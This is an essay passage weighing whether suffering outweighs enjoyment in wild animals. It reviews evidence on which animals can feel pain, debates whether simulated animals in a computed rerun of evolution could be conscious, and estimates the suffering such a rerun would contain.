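An animal that dies badly may still have had a good life. To find out whether most do, Ng proposed a new science, welfare biology, which would study welfare, defined as total enjoyment minus total suffering. He thought that animals that avoid starvation and manage to mate probably have positive welfare. But for each of these, dozens or thousands starve or are killed by predators, most of them well before they mature, and he found it "difficult to imagine a positive welfare for such a life".

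He illustrated the effect of the surplus with made-up numbers. Suppose an animal that survives to breed has a lifetime welfare of +2 and one that dies young has −1. If a parent has ten young and three survive, their total welfare is 6 − 7 = −1. If it has five young and two survive, the total is 4 − 3 = +1.

Ng also offered a mathematical argument, in which enjoyment and suffering are incentives. Success (surviving and breeding) feels good and failure feels bad, and the bigger the difference between them, the harder animals try to succeed. But feelings have a cost, such as the energy and brain tissue needed to produce them, and each additional unit of feeling costs more than the last. Let C_E be the cost of the enjoyment E that a successful animal feels, C_S the cost of the suffering S that a failing animal feels, and *n* the number of failures for each success. Ng assumed that selection makes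 E + S as large as possible for a fixed total cost C_E + *n*C_S. At the best solution,

*n*E′(C_E) = S′(C_S),

where E′ and S′ are the extra feeling obtained from one more unit of cost. An increase in the suffering of failure has to cover *n* animals, so it is worthwhile only if it is *n* times as effective. Each failing animal therefore suffers less than each successful one enjoys, and the difference grows as failure becomes more common. Ng called this a kind of "God-made fairness" between species. He nevertheless concluded, from the shape of a graph, that the greater number of failures more than makes up for it, so that total suffering exceeds total enjoyment. He named this result the Buddhist Premise.

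The graph misled him. In *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (Groff and Ng, 2019), Ng and the economist Zach Groff showed that the result depends on how quickly the returns diminish. If a cost C produces an amount of feeling C^*a*, with *a* between 0 and 1, returns always diminish, as Ng had assumed. But suffering predominates only if *a* is less than one half. With eight failures for each success, the model gives these results:

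| Value of *a* | Enjoyment of one success, compared with the suffering of one failure | Balance across all nine animals |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 times | Suffering is 4 times enjoyment |
| 1/2 | 8 times | Equal |
| 3/4 | 512 times | Enjoyment is 64 times suffering |

More generally, suffering predominates if the square of the function relating cost to feeling shows diminishing returns. Nobody has evidence about whether it does. Groff and Ng also tried a logarithmic function, by analogy with perception, where the smallest change people notice in a line's length is proportional to that length. With that function, suffering predominates when the total budget for feelings is large, and enjoyment predominates when it is small. They suggest that animals with more intense experiences may therefore be worse off on balance, though they can't say what the budget would correspond to in a real animal.

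The corrected model still has weaknesses. It counts only one success or failure per animal, so it leaves out other experiences, such as meals, illness and rest. Failure to breed is also a poor measure of suffering in some species. When Groff presented the paper, his discussant Michelle Graham pointed out that nearly all ants are workers that never reproduce, which is little evidence that their lives are bad. She added that evolution seldom finds the best solution to a problem, because it modifies what an animal's ancestors already had. The human spine, for instance, isn't what an engineer would design for walking upright.

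In the same talk, Groff said that the correction undermines only Ng's mathematical argument and does not directly challenge the simpler one about offspring that die young. *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes* (Horta, 2010) gives the fullest defence of that simpler argument. Horta, a philosopher, thinks people view nature too cheerfully because they picture large adult mammals, such as elephants and gazelles, whose pleasures may well make up for a painful death. Most animals are small, belong to species that have huge numbers of offspring, and die soon after they begin to feel anything. They have little time for pleasure, and usually die painfully from hunger or predation. Horta concludes that nature contains far more suffering than happiness.

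One objection is that many of these young never feel anything. Eggs have no experiences, and a newly hatched larva with an undeveloped brain may have none or only faint ones. Browning and Veit argue that evolution makes this likely, because a brain capable of suffering takes a lot of energy and brings little benefit to a larva whose survival depends on luck rather than behavior. Horta accepts that many young die before they can feel, but replies that many others don't, and that mild suffering still counts when vast numbers of animals undergo it. If nine-tenths of the fish's million eggs died before hatching, there would still be 100,000 hatchlings for every two survivors. But if hatchlings can't feel anything either, the number that can suffer could be thousands of times smaller, and population biology can't determine which animals can feel or from what age.

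The other objection is that the deaths are short. Ten minutes of dying is about 1/840,000 of a sixteen-year life, so it would have to be extraordinarily bad to outweigh the rest. But it is 1/144 of a one-day life, and Browning and Veit concede that their argument is weaker for short lives. They respond that a life of a few hours contains too little experience of any kind to add much to the total. They also accuse Horta of confusing the number of bad lives with the amount of suffering. Even if most animals have bad lives, most of the total time animals spend alive could be good, because the survivors live so much longer.

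Both sides have used the Atlantic cod as a test. Horta assumed that a cod lays two million eggs, that a tenth of them hatch, and that each hatchling suffers for ten seconds as it dies. He then divided by ten to allow for doubt about whether hatchlings are sentient. That gives 200,000 seconds of suffering, or about 2.3 days. Browning and Veit compared this with the lives of the two survivors, who live for 16 years each. They supposed that the dying hatchlings suffer at the maximum intensity of 100, and that the adults' lives are barely good, averaging +0.1 on the same scale. Even so, the adults' enjoyment is equivalent to 11.7 days at full intensity, about five times the suffering. (Browning and Veit give the ratio as more than eight, which doesn't follow from their figures.)

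But this comparison counts only one spawning. If a pair produced two million eggs in each of ten years, still only two offspring would survive on average, but the suffering would rise to 23 days, twice the enjoyment. If the adults' lives averaged +1 instead of +0.1, enjoyment would again exceed suffering, by a factor of five. If their lives were slightly bad on average, there would be no net enjoyment to offset the deaths. All these numbers are guesses, so the cod example can't settle the dispute.

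Browning and Veit give reasons to think that adult lives are often good. Many unpleasant feelings have a pleasant counterpart: a hungry animal enjoys its food, and a cold one enjoys curling up in a warm den. Young animals play, birds' brains appear to release opioids when they sing, and exploring may be enjoyable in itself. Being alive may itself feel mildly good, since an animal that values its life has a reason to keep it. They also doubt that prey animals live in constant fear. Prey feed and breed less when predators are around, but this could reflect caution without distress. Chronic stress also weakens the immune system, so selection should tend to limit it.

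These are good reasons to expect pleasure in nature, but they apply mainly to animals that get what they need. An animal that starves feels hunger without the satisfaction of eating. Where resources are scarce and most of the young die, a large share of animals may suffer from unmet needs without the pleasure of meeting them. Browning and Veit argue that the view that suffering predominates has rested on intuition, that intuitions can go either way, and that only measurements of animals' welfare in the wild could settle the question. They don't claim to have shown that enjoyment predominates.

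Few such measurements exist. According to *The Role of Emotional Suffering in the Animal Kingdom* (Veit, 2025), scientists paid very little attention to animal emotions at the height of behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied only observable behaviour, even though Darwin had written a book on the subject in 1872. The publications library of Wild Animal Initiative, which promotes research in this area, includes a 2026 paper by Janire Castellano Bueno and Vittoria Elliott on systematically including individual animals' feelings in wildlife research. The argument continues on the Effective Altruism Forum, where later posts that refer to *How much do wild animals suffer?*, which presented the corrected model, include "Most Animals Have Bad Lives", from August 2025, and a February 2026 post that tells readers not to "overupdate" on arguments about the evolutionary cost of feelings.

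On the evidence so far, most sentient lives are probably short and end badly if very young animals can feel, but it doesn't follow that most experience is bad. Whether good experience outweighs bad matters to a utilitarian who adds up welfare, but it matters less on some other moral views. Horta points out that on some views one animal's happiness can never make up for another's suffering, and on others an outcome can't be good while some individuals have lives that aren't worth living. Someone who holds either kind of view would object to nature, or to a faithful copy of it, even if most animals were happy. Browning and Veit accept that nature contains a great deal of suffering, whether or not good experience outweighs it.

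### Why evolution produces pain

Pain makes animals avoid injury. *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders* (Nesse and Schulkin, 2019) describes people born unable to feel pain, who accumulate damage to their skin and joints and die early. Some of the damage comes from accidents, and some from sitting or standing still, because they don't feel the discomfort that makes other people shift their weight. Leprosy can destroy the nerves that carry pain, and some patients who smoke have burned their fingers to the bone. Pain also keeps an injured animal from moving a wounded body part before it has healed. Genes account for about 40 percent of the variation in people's sensitivity to pain, so selection can change how much pain a species feels.

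Animals could in principle have evolved to be motivated by pleasure alone, with a large reward for eating and a small one for starving. Ng's explanation for why they didn't relies on the same diminishing returns as his model: a moderate reward together with a moderate punishment usually takes fewer resources than a reward twice as large, and motivates the animal just as well. This explanation is unaffected by the 2019 correction, which concerned only the totals, but it still depends on untested assumptions about the resources that reward and punishment require.

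An animal would fare best with just enough pain to keep it safe. Selection tends to produce more than that, because too little pain is much more dangerous than too much. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse compares this with a smoke detector, whose false alarms over burnt toast people tolerate to be sure that it will go off in a fire. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) applies the idea to defences such as pain, anxiety, vomiting and cough, which usually do little harm compared with the catastrophe they may prevent.

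Suppose a hare hears a rustle in the grass. Running uses one unit of energy, and staying put when there is a fox does as much harm as losing a hundred. The hare should run whenever the chance of a fox is greater than one in a hundred. If every rustle were just above that threshold, about 99 of every 100 frights would be false alarms, but running each time would still be the best way for the hare to stay alive. Pain works similarly when an animal can't tell how serious an injury is. Nesse and Schulkin see evidence of this in medicine, where doctors can often block a patient's pain without doing any harm. Blocking pain is sometimes harmful, though. Arthritis patients who take anti-inflammatory drugs, for example, tend to wear out their joints faster.

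Pain can also outlast its usefulness. After an injury, the surrounding tissue becomes more sensitive, which protects it while it heals. Repeated injuries can make an animal more sensitive in general, which may help it in a dangerous place. But greater sensitivity means that smaller disturbances hurt, and if that pain raises sensitivity further, the animal can end up with pain that is no longer related to an injury. Nesse and Schulkin suggest that this is one origin of chronic pain. Parasites and microbes may also be part of the explanation. According to *Neuroimmune Pain and Its Manipulation by Pathogens* (2025), some of them manipulate their hosts' pain, and the ability to become more sensitive may help hosts resist.

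Selection has the least influence over pain at the end of life. An animal certain to die without breeding again leaves the same number of offspring whether it dies peacefully or in agony, so easing its death would not help a gene spread. Browning and Veit accept this but think dying animals may benefit from a mechanism that evolved for another purpose. Severe danger triggers natural painkillers that let a wounded animal keep running, and the same chemicals may dull the pain of one that fails to get away. A starving animal is probably less likely to get such relief, because hunger drives it to look for food and may well continue after it is too weak to look.

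## Whether simulated animals would feel anything

A simulated hare that starves to death suffers only if real hares can suffer and a simulation of one can too. Biologists can look for evidence of suffering in real animals by experiment, for instance by seeing whether an injured octopus seeks pain relief. No experiment can yet show whether a program feels anything, so the answer for simulated animals depends on which theory of consciousness is right.

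### Which real animals can feel

An animal can detect damage without feeling pain. Most animals have nociceptors, nerve cells that respond to harmful heat, pressure or chemicals, and these can trigger a reflex before any signal reaches the brain. Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023), in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects’ welfare?*, call this unconscious process nociception and use "pain" only for the unpleasant experience that often accompanies an injury. Since animals can't describe their experiences, researchers look for behaviour that a reflex wouldn't explain.

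In 2021 the biologist Robyn Crook let octopuses choose between two chambers, then injected some with acetic acid in the chamber they preferred. Those octopuses avoided that chamber afterwards, while octopuses injected with salt water did not. Crook then gave the injured animals a local anaesthetic in the other chamber, and they came to prefer that one. A withdrawal reflex can't make an octopus return to the place where the pain stopped. Similarly, Lynne Sneddon reported in 2012 that zebrafish injected with acid would leave a chamber with gravel and plants for a bare one if the water there contained a painkiller.

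*The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (New York University, 2024) states that there is strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds. It says consciousness is at least a realistic possibility in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects. About 480 researchers had signed it within months. One researcher, writing in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, called these claims a "broad overstatement". For fish and insects, however, the declaration claims only that consciousness is possible, which is much easier to defend than claiming it is probable.

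Jonathan Birch, a philosopher, uses a similar standard in his book *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He calls an animal a "sentience candidate" if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is detailed enough to suggest precautions. He includes insects. In 2021 Birch and his colleagues had proposed eight criteria for judging such evidence. Four concern the nervous system:

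- It has nociceptors.
- It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
- Its nociceptors connect to those regions.
- Painkillers, or similar chemicals that the animal makes itself, change its response to injury.

The other four concern behaviour:

- The animal weighs the risk of injury against rewards.
- It tends its wounds.
- It learns to avoid harm.
- It seeks painkillers when injured.

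Octopuses meet seven of the eight, according to ScienceAlert, and British law has recognised them and crabs as sentient since 2022.

*Can insects feel pain?* (Gibbons, Crump and colleagues, 2022) applied the same criteria to six orders of insects. Adult flies and mosquitoes, and adult cockroaches and termites, met six criteria, which counts as strong evidence. The Biologist's *Six-legged suffering* points out that some animals protected by the British law scored lower. Three other orders showed substantial evidence. No insect clearly failed any criterion, but most combinations of order and criterion had received little or no research. The evidence was also weaker for young insects than for adults, which matters because most of the animals that die through natural selection are young.

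Bees, wasps and ants met four criteria in the 2022 review. *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* later added a fifth by showing that bumblebees tend the part of the body that was hurt, a behaviour that requires the brain. The paper concludes that the evidence for pain in this group might now count as strong.

*Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant* (Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes, November 2026) is harder to interpret. The researchers removed the end of one leg from some black garden ants, burned the same part on others, and later put these and uninjured ants on a slowly heating plate. Four days after the injury, ants with an amputation began to walk faster at 36 °C, while uninjured ants did so only at 38 °C. This resembles allodynia, a condition in people in which nerve damage makes ordinary warmth or touch painful. But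 the burned ants did not speed up until 40 °C, although they began to spend more time moving at a lower temperature than uninjured ants did. The researchers had shown that healthy ants like 32 °C and avoid 38 °C, but had not tested 36 °C, which may already be unpleasant to a healthy ant.

Even good evidence about insects would apply to only a small fraction of the animals in a rerun. By the counts used for the computation estimates, about 98 percent of animals are nematodes, and nearly all the rest are arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and crustaceans. Most of the arthropods are mites and springtails, so insects may be only about one animal in a thousand. *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* (Elwood, 2023) reports behaviour consistent with pain in crustaceans, insects and, to a lesser extent, spiders, and says that other arthropods have received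 little attention.

The evidence for nematodes is much weaker. In the discussion of *Short research summary can insects feel pain*, Meghan Barrett, who worked on both the insect review and the ant study, says that *C. elegans* does not meet the criterion of having brain regions that combine information. Biologists have mapped every connection between the worm's 302 neurons, so she considers the result evidence that it lacks such a region rather than a gap in the research.

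Yet the worm does some of what counts as evidence of pain in other animals. Dipon Ghosh and colleagues found in 2016 that hungry worms were more likely than well-fed ones to cross a ring of concentrated sugar solution, which draws water out of their bodies, to reach the smell of food. Shore crabs make a similar trade-off between avoiding bright light and avoiding a shelter where they have received electric shocks. Either very few neurons are enough for feeling, or such trade-offs are weaker evidence of feeling than they appear to be in crabs. The second seems more likely, because a few neurons that respond to both hunger and danger could produce the worm's behaviour, but nobody can rule out the first.

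### The argument that a simulation could feel

Chalmers, the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Christof Koch, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith signed the New York Declaration, but they disagree about whether a conventional computer could be conscious. Chalmers is the most sympathetic to the idea, and his argument supports computational functionalism, the view that certain computations are enough to produce consciousness, whatever machine performs them. Bostrom and Shulman also hold this view, and say that a sufficiently accurate simulation of a human brain would be conscious.

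In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) imagines a surgeon who replaces a person's neurons one by one with silicon chips. Each chip responds to every signal exactly as the original neuron would, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the final, all-silicon brain has no experiences, then consciousness must have disappeared during the replacement, either suddenly or gradually.

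If consciousness disappeared suddenly as chips replaced a person's neurons, replacing a single neuron would switch off a whole field of experience, which would be unlike anything else in nature. If it faded gradually, at some stage the person would say and believe he had a throbbing headache while feeling only a twinge. He would reason as well as anyone and still be wrong about nearly all his own experiences. Chalmers finds both possibilities much less plausible than the chips preserving consciousness.

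Chalmers extends the argument to computers that simulate a brain without a separate chip for each neuron. He imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people who pass messages to one another, then giving each person more neurons to handle, until one person does all the work and keeps the state of every neuron in written notes. An ordinary processor works in much the same way, updating the stored state of one neuron after another. Chalmers argues that the experience survives as long as the pattern of cause and effect among the neurons survives every step.

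The philosopher Ned Block objects that the argument assumes its conclusion. If consciousness depends on biological material, replacing that material would change the person's experience, whether or not he noticed. Chalmers accepts that he has no proof, but argues that anyone who takes Block's position must also accept that a rational, attentive person could be hopelessly wrong about what he feels.

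A more serious objection is that no chip could do a neuron's job. Seth gives examples from the philosopher Rosa Cao in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). Nitric oxide, a signalling gas, passes freely through cell membranes, so a replacement neuron would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals, which a silicon chip wouldn't need to do. If the replacements changed how the brain worked, we would have no reason to expect its experiences to stay the same.

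Chalmers replies that his principle concerns only systems with the same organisation as a conscious brain. This defends the principle, but it may then apply to few systems. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could be true even if only systems made of neurons and similar cells can be conscious, since the laws of nature might prevent other materials from having the right organisation. But a simulation has an advantage over a chip, because a programmer can calculate the concentration of nitric oxide throughout a simulated brain without building any detectors. This would take much more computation, and the result would still be an approximation.

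The argument has two other gaps when applied to a rerun. It relies on a person who can make judgments about his experiences, which a fish or a worm probably can't do. If a fish's pain faded while its behaviour stayed the same, the fish would not be mistaken about anything. Extending the conclusion to fish requires assuming that the same law connects brains to experience in every species. That assumption is reasonable, but the thought experiment doesn't establish it.

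The other gap is that simulated evolution would produce new brains rather than copies of real ones, and their neurons might be arranged differently from those of any animal on Earth. Even if an exact copy of an octopus brain would be conscious, a functionalist would still have to decide whether a newly evolved brain performed the computations that consciousness requires.

Programmers could at least repeat Crook's experiment on a simulated animal and see whether it sought pain relief. Such behaviour would be better evidence than a language model's statement that it is in pain, because a language model was trained on millions of human descriptions of pain and can reproduce them. Birch calls this the gaming problem. A simulated animal that evolved without access to human writing would have had no such descriptions to imitate.

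### Why a computer might feel nothing

A common objection to conscious simulations is that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. Seth uses this comparison to argue that a simulation is guaranteed to have a property of the original only if computation is sufficient for that property. A reader's comment on *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* gives the usual reply that a simulated calculator really does add. Seth would agree, because adding is a computation. The rainstorm comparison can't resolve the actual disagreement, which is whether feeling pain is more like adding or more like rain.

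*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) argues that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious must identify something relevant to consciousness that the simulation lacks. Integrated information theory and biological naturalism each propose a candidate.

According to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, consciousness depends on how strongly a system's physical parts affect one another as a whole. The theory measures this with a quantity called Φ (phi). If signals travel through a network in only one direction, the whole adds nothing to its parts, so Φ is zero and the network has no experience. Feedback loops can raise Φ, but only if they exist in the hardware. A processor's circuits have the same layout whether it is simulating a fox or adding numbers, and they divide into many small units with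 little influence on one another.

*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains that, under this theory, even a flawless simulation of a human brain on a digital computer would not be conscious. The theory doesn't require living tissue, however, and an electronic brain could be conscious if it had a physical circuit for each neuron in the original brain, connected in the same way.

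In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised what is probably the most damaging objection to the theory. He showed that a large, regular grid of simple logic gates, which does nothing anyone would call intelligent, could have a higher Φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious and replied that intuitions about grids are not evidence. He pointed out that parts of the brain involved in seeing space are arranged like grids.

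Bostrom and Shulman reject the theory for a related reason. They think a good theory of consciousness should help explain why people believe they are conscious and talk about it, but under this one a system could have any amount of consciousness regardless of what it can do. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) defends that separation, arguing that consciousness is about "being" and not "doing". The separation has an awkward consequence if a rerun succeeds, because simulated people would eventually complain of toothache through the same sequence of brain events as real people but would be mistaken about feeling pain.

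Seth defends a form of biological naturalism which holds that only living things can be conscious, though some may not be. He starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts the signals it receives and corrects its errors. Some of those signals come from inside the body, and predicting them helps the animal regulate its temperature, blood pressure and energy. In his view, emotions and the sense of being a self come from this regulation. The regulation extends down to individual cells, which must keep rebuilding themselves to stay alive, and computers do not do this. Seth therefore thinks real artificial consciousness would probably require a machine that was in some sense alive, though he grants he may be wrong.

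One of his examples shows how evolution can tie a function to the material that performs it. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson used a genetic algorithm to evolve circuits on reconfigurable chips. Some of the circuits relied on where components sat relative to the chip's power supply, and others worked only near a particular room temperature. Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to exploit the chemistry of neurons in the same way. In a simulated rerun, selection could exploit only what the program contained, so simulated brains would come to depend on simulated chemistry, or on no chemistry at all if the program left it out.

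Even philosophers who share Seth's general view doubt some of its details. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but thinks the emphasis on prediction is probably a mistake. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things.

Eric Schwitzgebel, also a philosopher, makes a broader objection in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026). If frogs are conscious, some biological naturalists would predict that a computerised frog could never match a real frog's behaviour and general abilities. Schwitzgebel finds this speculative, because computers already imitate many continuous and parallel processes well. The prediction would be wrong if simulated frogs in a rerun hunted, learned and escaped from simulated herons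 as well as real frogs do. If computers couldn't support such behaviour, the rerun would probably fail long before it produced anything like a human.

Other biological naturalists would say that the computerised frog might match the real one and still feel nothing. But then consciousness would make no difference to any ability we normally associate with it, and Schwitzgebel thinks that claim needs an argument. He adds that intelligent aliens have plausibly evolved from many different materials, and that it would be a strange coincidence if ours were among the few that allow experience.

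Seth can answer that consciousness, unlike intelligence, is not about what a system does, or at least not mainly. A computer might produce a frog's behaviour without the bodily regulation that, on this view, makes a frog feel. This position is coherent, but we have no way to check whether it is true, because the simulated frog would pass all the same tests as the real one.

None of these theories has enough support to rule out the others, so anyone planning a rerun would have to take seriously both the possibility that the animals could feel and the possibility that none of them could.

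### How much detail feeling would need

If integrated information theory or Seth's version of biological naturalism is right, an animal simulated on a conventional computer would not be conscious at any level of detail. If functionalism is right, whether it is conscious could depend on the level of detail. For a fruit fly, which has about 100,000 neurons, the possible levels of detail vary widely.

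| What the program simulates | FLOP/s for one fly | Would the fly feel, if functionalism is true and real flies feel? |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons divided into many segments | 10^14 to 10^15 | Very likely |
| Simple neurons that add up inputs and fire | 10^10 | Quite possibly |
| Behaviour only, using a few rules | 10^4 | Very unlikely |
| The number of flies | Almost none | No |

The first two rows use the neuron models described earlier. The third assumes that the program makes 100 decisions a second, each taking 100 arithmetic steps.

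Chalmers's principle requires a simulation to match the original "at a fine enough grain", which he defines as a level of detail that determines how the animal would behave in any situation. He thinks simulating individual neurons is probably detailed enough, and that something coarser might be. A simulation that divides each neuron into segments easily meets this standard if it also includes the chemicals that affect how neurons respond. Further detail would add computation without making the fly any more likely to feel anything.

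Simulations with simple neurons are harder to judge. Shiu and colleagues' model of the fly brain can't learn, because its connections never change in strength. It also leaves out the slower chemical signals that help to control hunger, sleep and responses to injury. Such a fly could meet Birch's criterion of having nociceptors connected to the right parts of the brain, but it couldn't meet his criteria of learning to avoid harm or responding to a painkiller.

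These are limits of one model, not of simple neurons in general. Programmers can make connections change with use for little extra computation, and a rerun would need this feature because animals that can't learn are unlikely to evolve into animals that can reason. Networks of simple neurons might then evolve their own ways to perform the functions of hunger and pain. Under some functionalist theories, most of these animals still wouldn't be conscious. For instance, if consciousness requires a brain to monitor its own mental states, a fly may not be conscious in nature or in a simulation.

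A program could also reproduce an animal's behaviour without simulating its brain. In the extreme case, it could look up each response in a table that lists every possible history of sensations. Kanai and Ma had earlier proposed a definition on which such a table would be equivalent to a brain. Let b_x(w) be what a system does if it starts in internal state x and then receives the sequence of inputs w. On that definition, states x and y are the same if

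b_x(w) = b_y(w) for every possible w.

The table passes this test because it always gives the right response. In their 2026 paper, Kanai and Ma therefore also require the internal parts to affect one another in the same way. If an injury erased a fox's memory of its den's location, the fox would look for the den in the wrong places but hunt as well as before. A table has no single memory to erase, because it has a separate entry for every situation in which the memory would have mattered.

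Nobody could build such a table anyway. If an animal could receive any one of ten sensations each second, the table would need 10^100 entries to cover the possible histories of its first 100 seconds, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A practical program has to generate behaviour from something much smaller. A few rules could produce a fly that only circles fruit and avoids shadows, but that fly would fail most of Birch's criteria. To match a real fly in every situation, the program would have to learn, remember and weigh risks, and a functionalist could then no longer dismiss the possibility that it felt something.

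Even very simple programs might feel something. Bostrom and Shulman note that many theories of consciousness, taken literally, imply that extremely simple systems could be conscious to some degree, though they add that the theories or the literal readings could be wrong.

A program can represent all the flies in a forest with one number and use an equation such as Verhulst's to calculate how that number changes. When it falls from 1,000 to 900, no individual fly has died, because the program represents only the total, and none of the three theories gives any reason to think that something suffered.

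### Computation and moral risk

For a given species, then, the simulations that require the least computation are also the least likely to contain suffering. Bostrom and Shulman make the more general claim that significant degrees of consciousness require significant computation and complexity. But computation alone isn't sufficient. A functionalist has no reason to think a simulated pond feels anything, even though simulating its every ripple takes an enormous number of calculations.

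Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP for a whole rerun allows each worm neuron about 33 arithmetic steps a second. If one update takes ten steps, as in the fly model, each neuron can update only about three times a second. A signal would then take about a second to pass from a sensory neuron through one intermediate neuron to a muscle, which leaves little room for anything beyond a reflex. These worms would be even less likely to feel than real ones. If the programmers used tens of thousands of times as much computation to simulate Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, a functionalist would think the worms about as likely to feel as real worms are.

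The first feasible rerun would therefore probably have worms that were unlikely to suffer. But programmers couldn't rule out suffering across the whole rerun by using simple neurons. To succeed, the rerun would need some animals that could learn, plan and eventually talk. If simple neurons were enough for all that, a functionalist would have good reason to think they were enough for feeling too.

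The amount of computation is also a poor guide to risk across species. A frog has about 16 million neurons, and simulating it with simple neurons would take 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The same computing power could simulate about 4,400 worms with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. If functionalism is true, the frog is much more likely to feel pain than any of the worms.

The type of computer could matter as well. Neuromorphic chips imitate the structure of nervous systems, and some use much less energy than ordinary processors. According to integrated information theory, a chip with a separate physical circuit for each neuron and the right feedback loops could be conscious, even if an ordinary computer running the same network could not. Seth also thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains. Moving a rerun to such chips to save electricity might therefore give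 its animals the capacity to suffer without changing their behavior.

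## How much suffering one rerun would contain

If simulated animals can suffer, we can estimate the total suffering in a rerun by multiplying the number of animals by how long they live, how likely each kind is to be sentient and how intensely it can feel. Several of these inputs are guesses, so the total below is only an illustration, but it shows which guesses matter most.

### Counting animal-years

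An animal-year is one animal living for one year. A population of ten hares adds ten animal-years every year, even if some die and new ones replace them. Cotra's figures, a population of 10^21 nematodes over 10^16 seconds (about 3 × 10^8 years), give 3 × 10^29 animal-years.

Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that about 10^19 insects and other small arthropods are alive today. If the population had been that size since insects appeared about 4 × 10^8 years ago, the total would be about 4 × 10^27 animal-years.

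Nearly all vertebrates are fish. *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations* (Grilo, 2025) uses a published estimate of 10^15 wild fish, compared with about 4 × 10^11 wild birds and mammals. Over 4 × 10^8 years, a population of 10^15 fish would add up to 4 × 10^23 animal-years. The fish estimate may be too high. Reducing Suffering gives a range from 10^13 to 10^15 or more, and Live Science gives only 3.5 × 10^12, which would make the vertebrate total about 300 times smaller.

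Live Science also estimates that 4.5 × 10^27 animals have ever lived, far fewer than these figures imply. It reached this number by multiplying 385 million past species of insect by 10^19 insects. But 10^19 is the total number of insects alive today across all species, so it should not be multiplied by the number of species. The calculation also ignores generations. If a nematode lives for a month, 3 × 10^29 animal-years contain about 4 × 10^30 nematodes.

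Counting in animal-years gives little weight to animals that die young. Ten thousand hatchlings that each live for an hour count the same as one adult fish that lives for just over a year. If most suffering happens during dying, the totals below are too low for species with many short-lived young.

### Sentience and welfare weights

*Welfare Range Estimates*, by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, is the best-known attempt to compare how intensely different species can feel. An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst it can feel at any one time, as a fraction of the human range. If a fish has a range of 0.1, and both its range and the human range extend equally far above and below neutral, its worst minute is a tenth as bad as a person's.

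Using these ranges as moral weights requires assuming both hedonism and unitarianism. Hedonism is the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly. Unitarianism is the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them.

The researchers searched the scientific literature for evidence of more than 90 traits in 11 farmed species. These were traits that might affect how intensely an animal feels, such as how it learns and makes decisions. In most of their models, an animal with more of these traits gets a wider range. The middle estimates are 0.515 for pigs, 0.332 for chickens, 0.089 for carp, 0.056 for salmon, 0.013 for black soldier flies and 0.002 for silkworms. These estimates already include the probability that the animal is sentient, so multiplying them by that probability again would count it twice.

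*Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, the project's technical document by Duffy, lists the probabilities of sentience separately. They average 45 percent for carp and salmon, 30 percent for ants, 26 percent for spiders and 7 percent for the worm *C. elegans*. The starting figures came from guesses that three researchers made in 2019. Evidence about traits changed them by no more than six percentage points for these animals, but it made more difference for some others, lowering the figure for black soldier flies from 46 percent to 29 percent. The median for *C. elegans* is 0.4 percent, so its average depends on a minority of simulations in which the worm was much more likely to be sentient.

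Dividing Duffy's average welfare ranges by these probabilities gives the weight each animal would have if it is sentient. The weights are 0.3 to 0.4 for the two fish and 0.15 to 0.2 for black soldier flies and silkworms. The project gave no weight for mites, springtails or nematodes. The table uses 0.1 for small arthropods and 0.01 for nematodes, and the nematode figure is a guess.

| Animals | Animal-years | Probability of sentience | Weight if sentient | Weighted years |
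|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertebrates, nearly all fish | 4 × 10^23 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 5 × 10^22 |
| Insects and other small arthropods | 4 × 10^27 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 10^26 |
| Nematodes | 3 × 10^29 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 2 × 10^26 |

One weighted year represents as much capacity for feeling as a person has in a year. The rerun contains 5 × 10^22 weighted years if only vertebrates are counted. Including insects raises the total about 2,000-fold, to 10^26, and including nematodes as well triples it to 3 × 10^26. Without the weights and probabilities, insects would raise the total about 10,000-fold, and nematodes would raise it almost another 100-fold.

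Estimating suffering from the capacity for it requires two more factors. The first is average intensity, since few animals spend their whole lives feeling as bad as they can. If they suffer at a tenth of their maximum intensity on average, the total falls to 3 × 10^25. The second is the chance that a simulated animal feels what the real one would, since the probabilities used so far are for real animals. If that chance is one in ten, the total falls further, to 3 × 10^24. Applying the same two factors to every species leaves the ratios between the groups unchanged.

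The result is an average over very different possibilities and shouldn't be read as a prediction. On the table's figures, there is a 93 percent chance that nematodes feel nothing and add no suffering, and a 7 percent chance that they add 3 × 10^27 weighted years, ten times the total for all the animals together.

### How far to trust the weights

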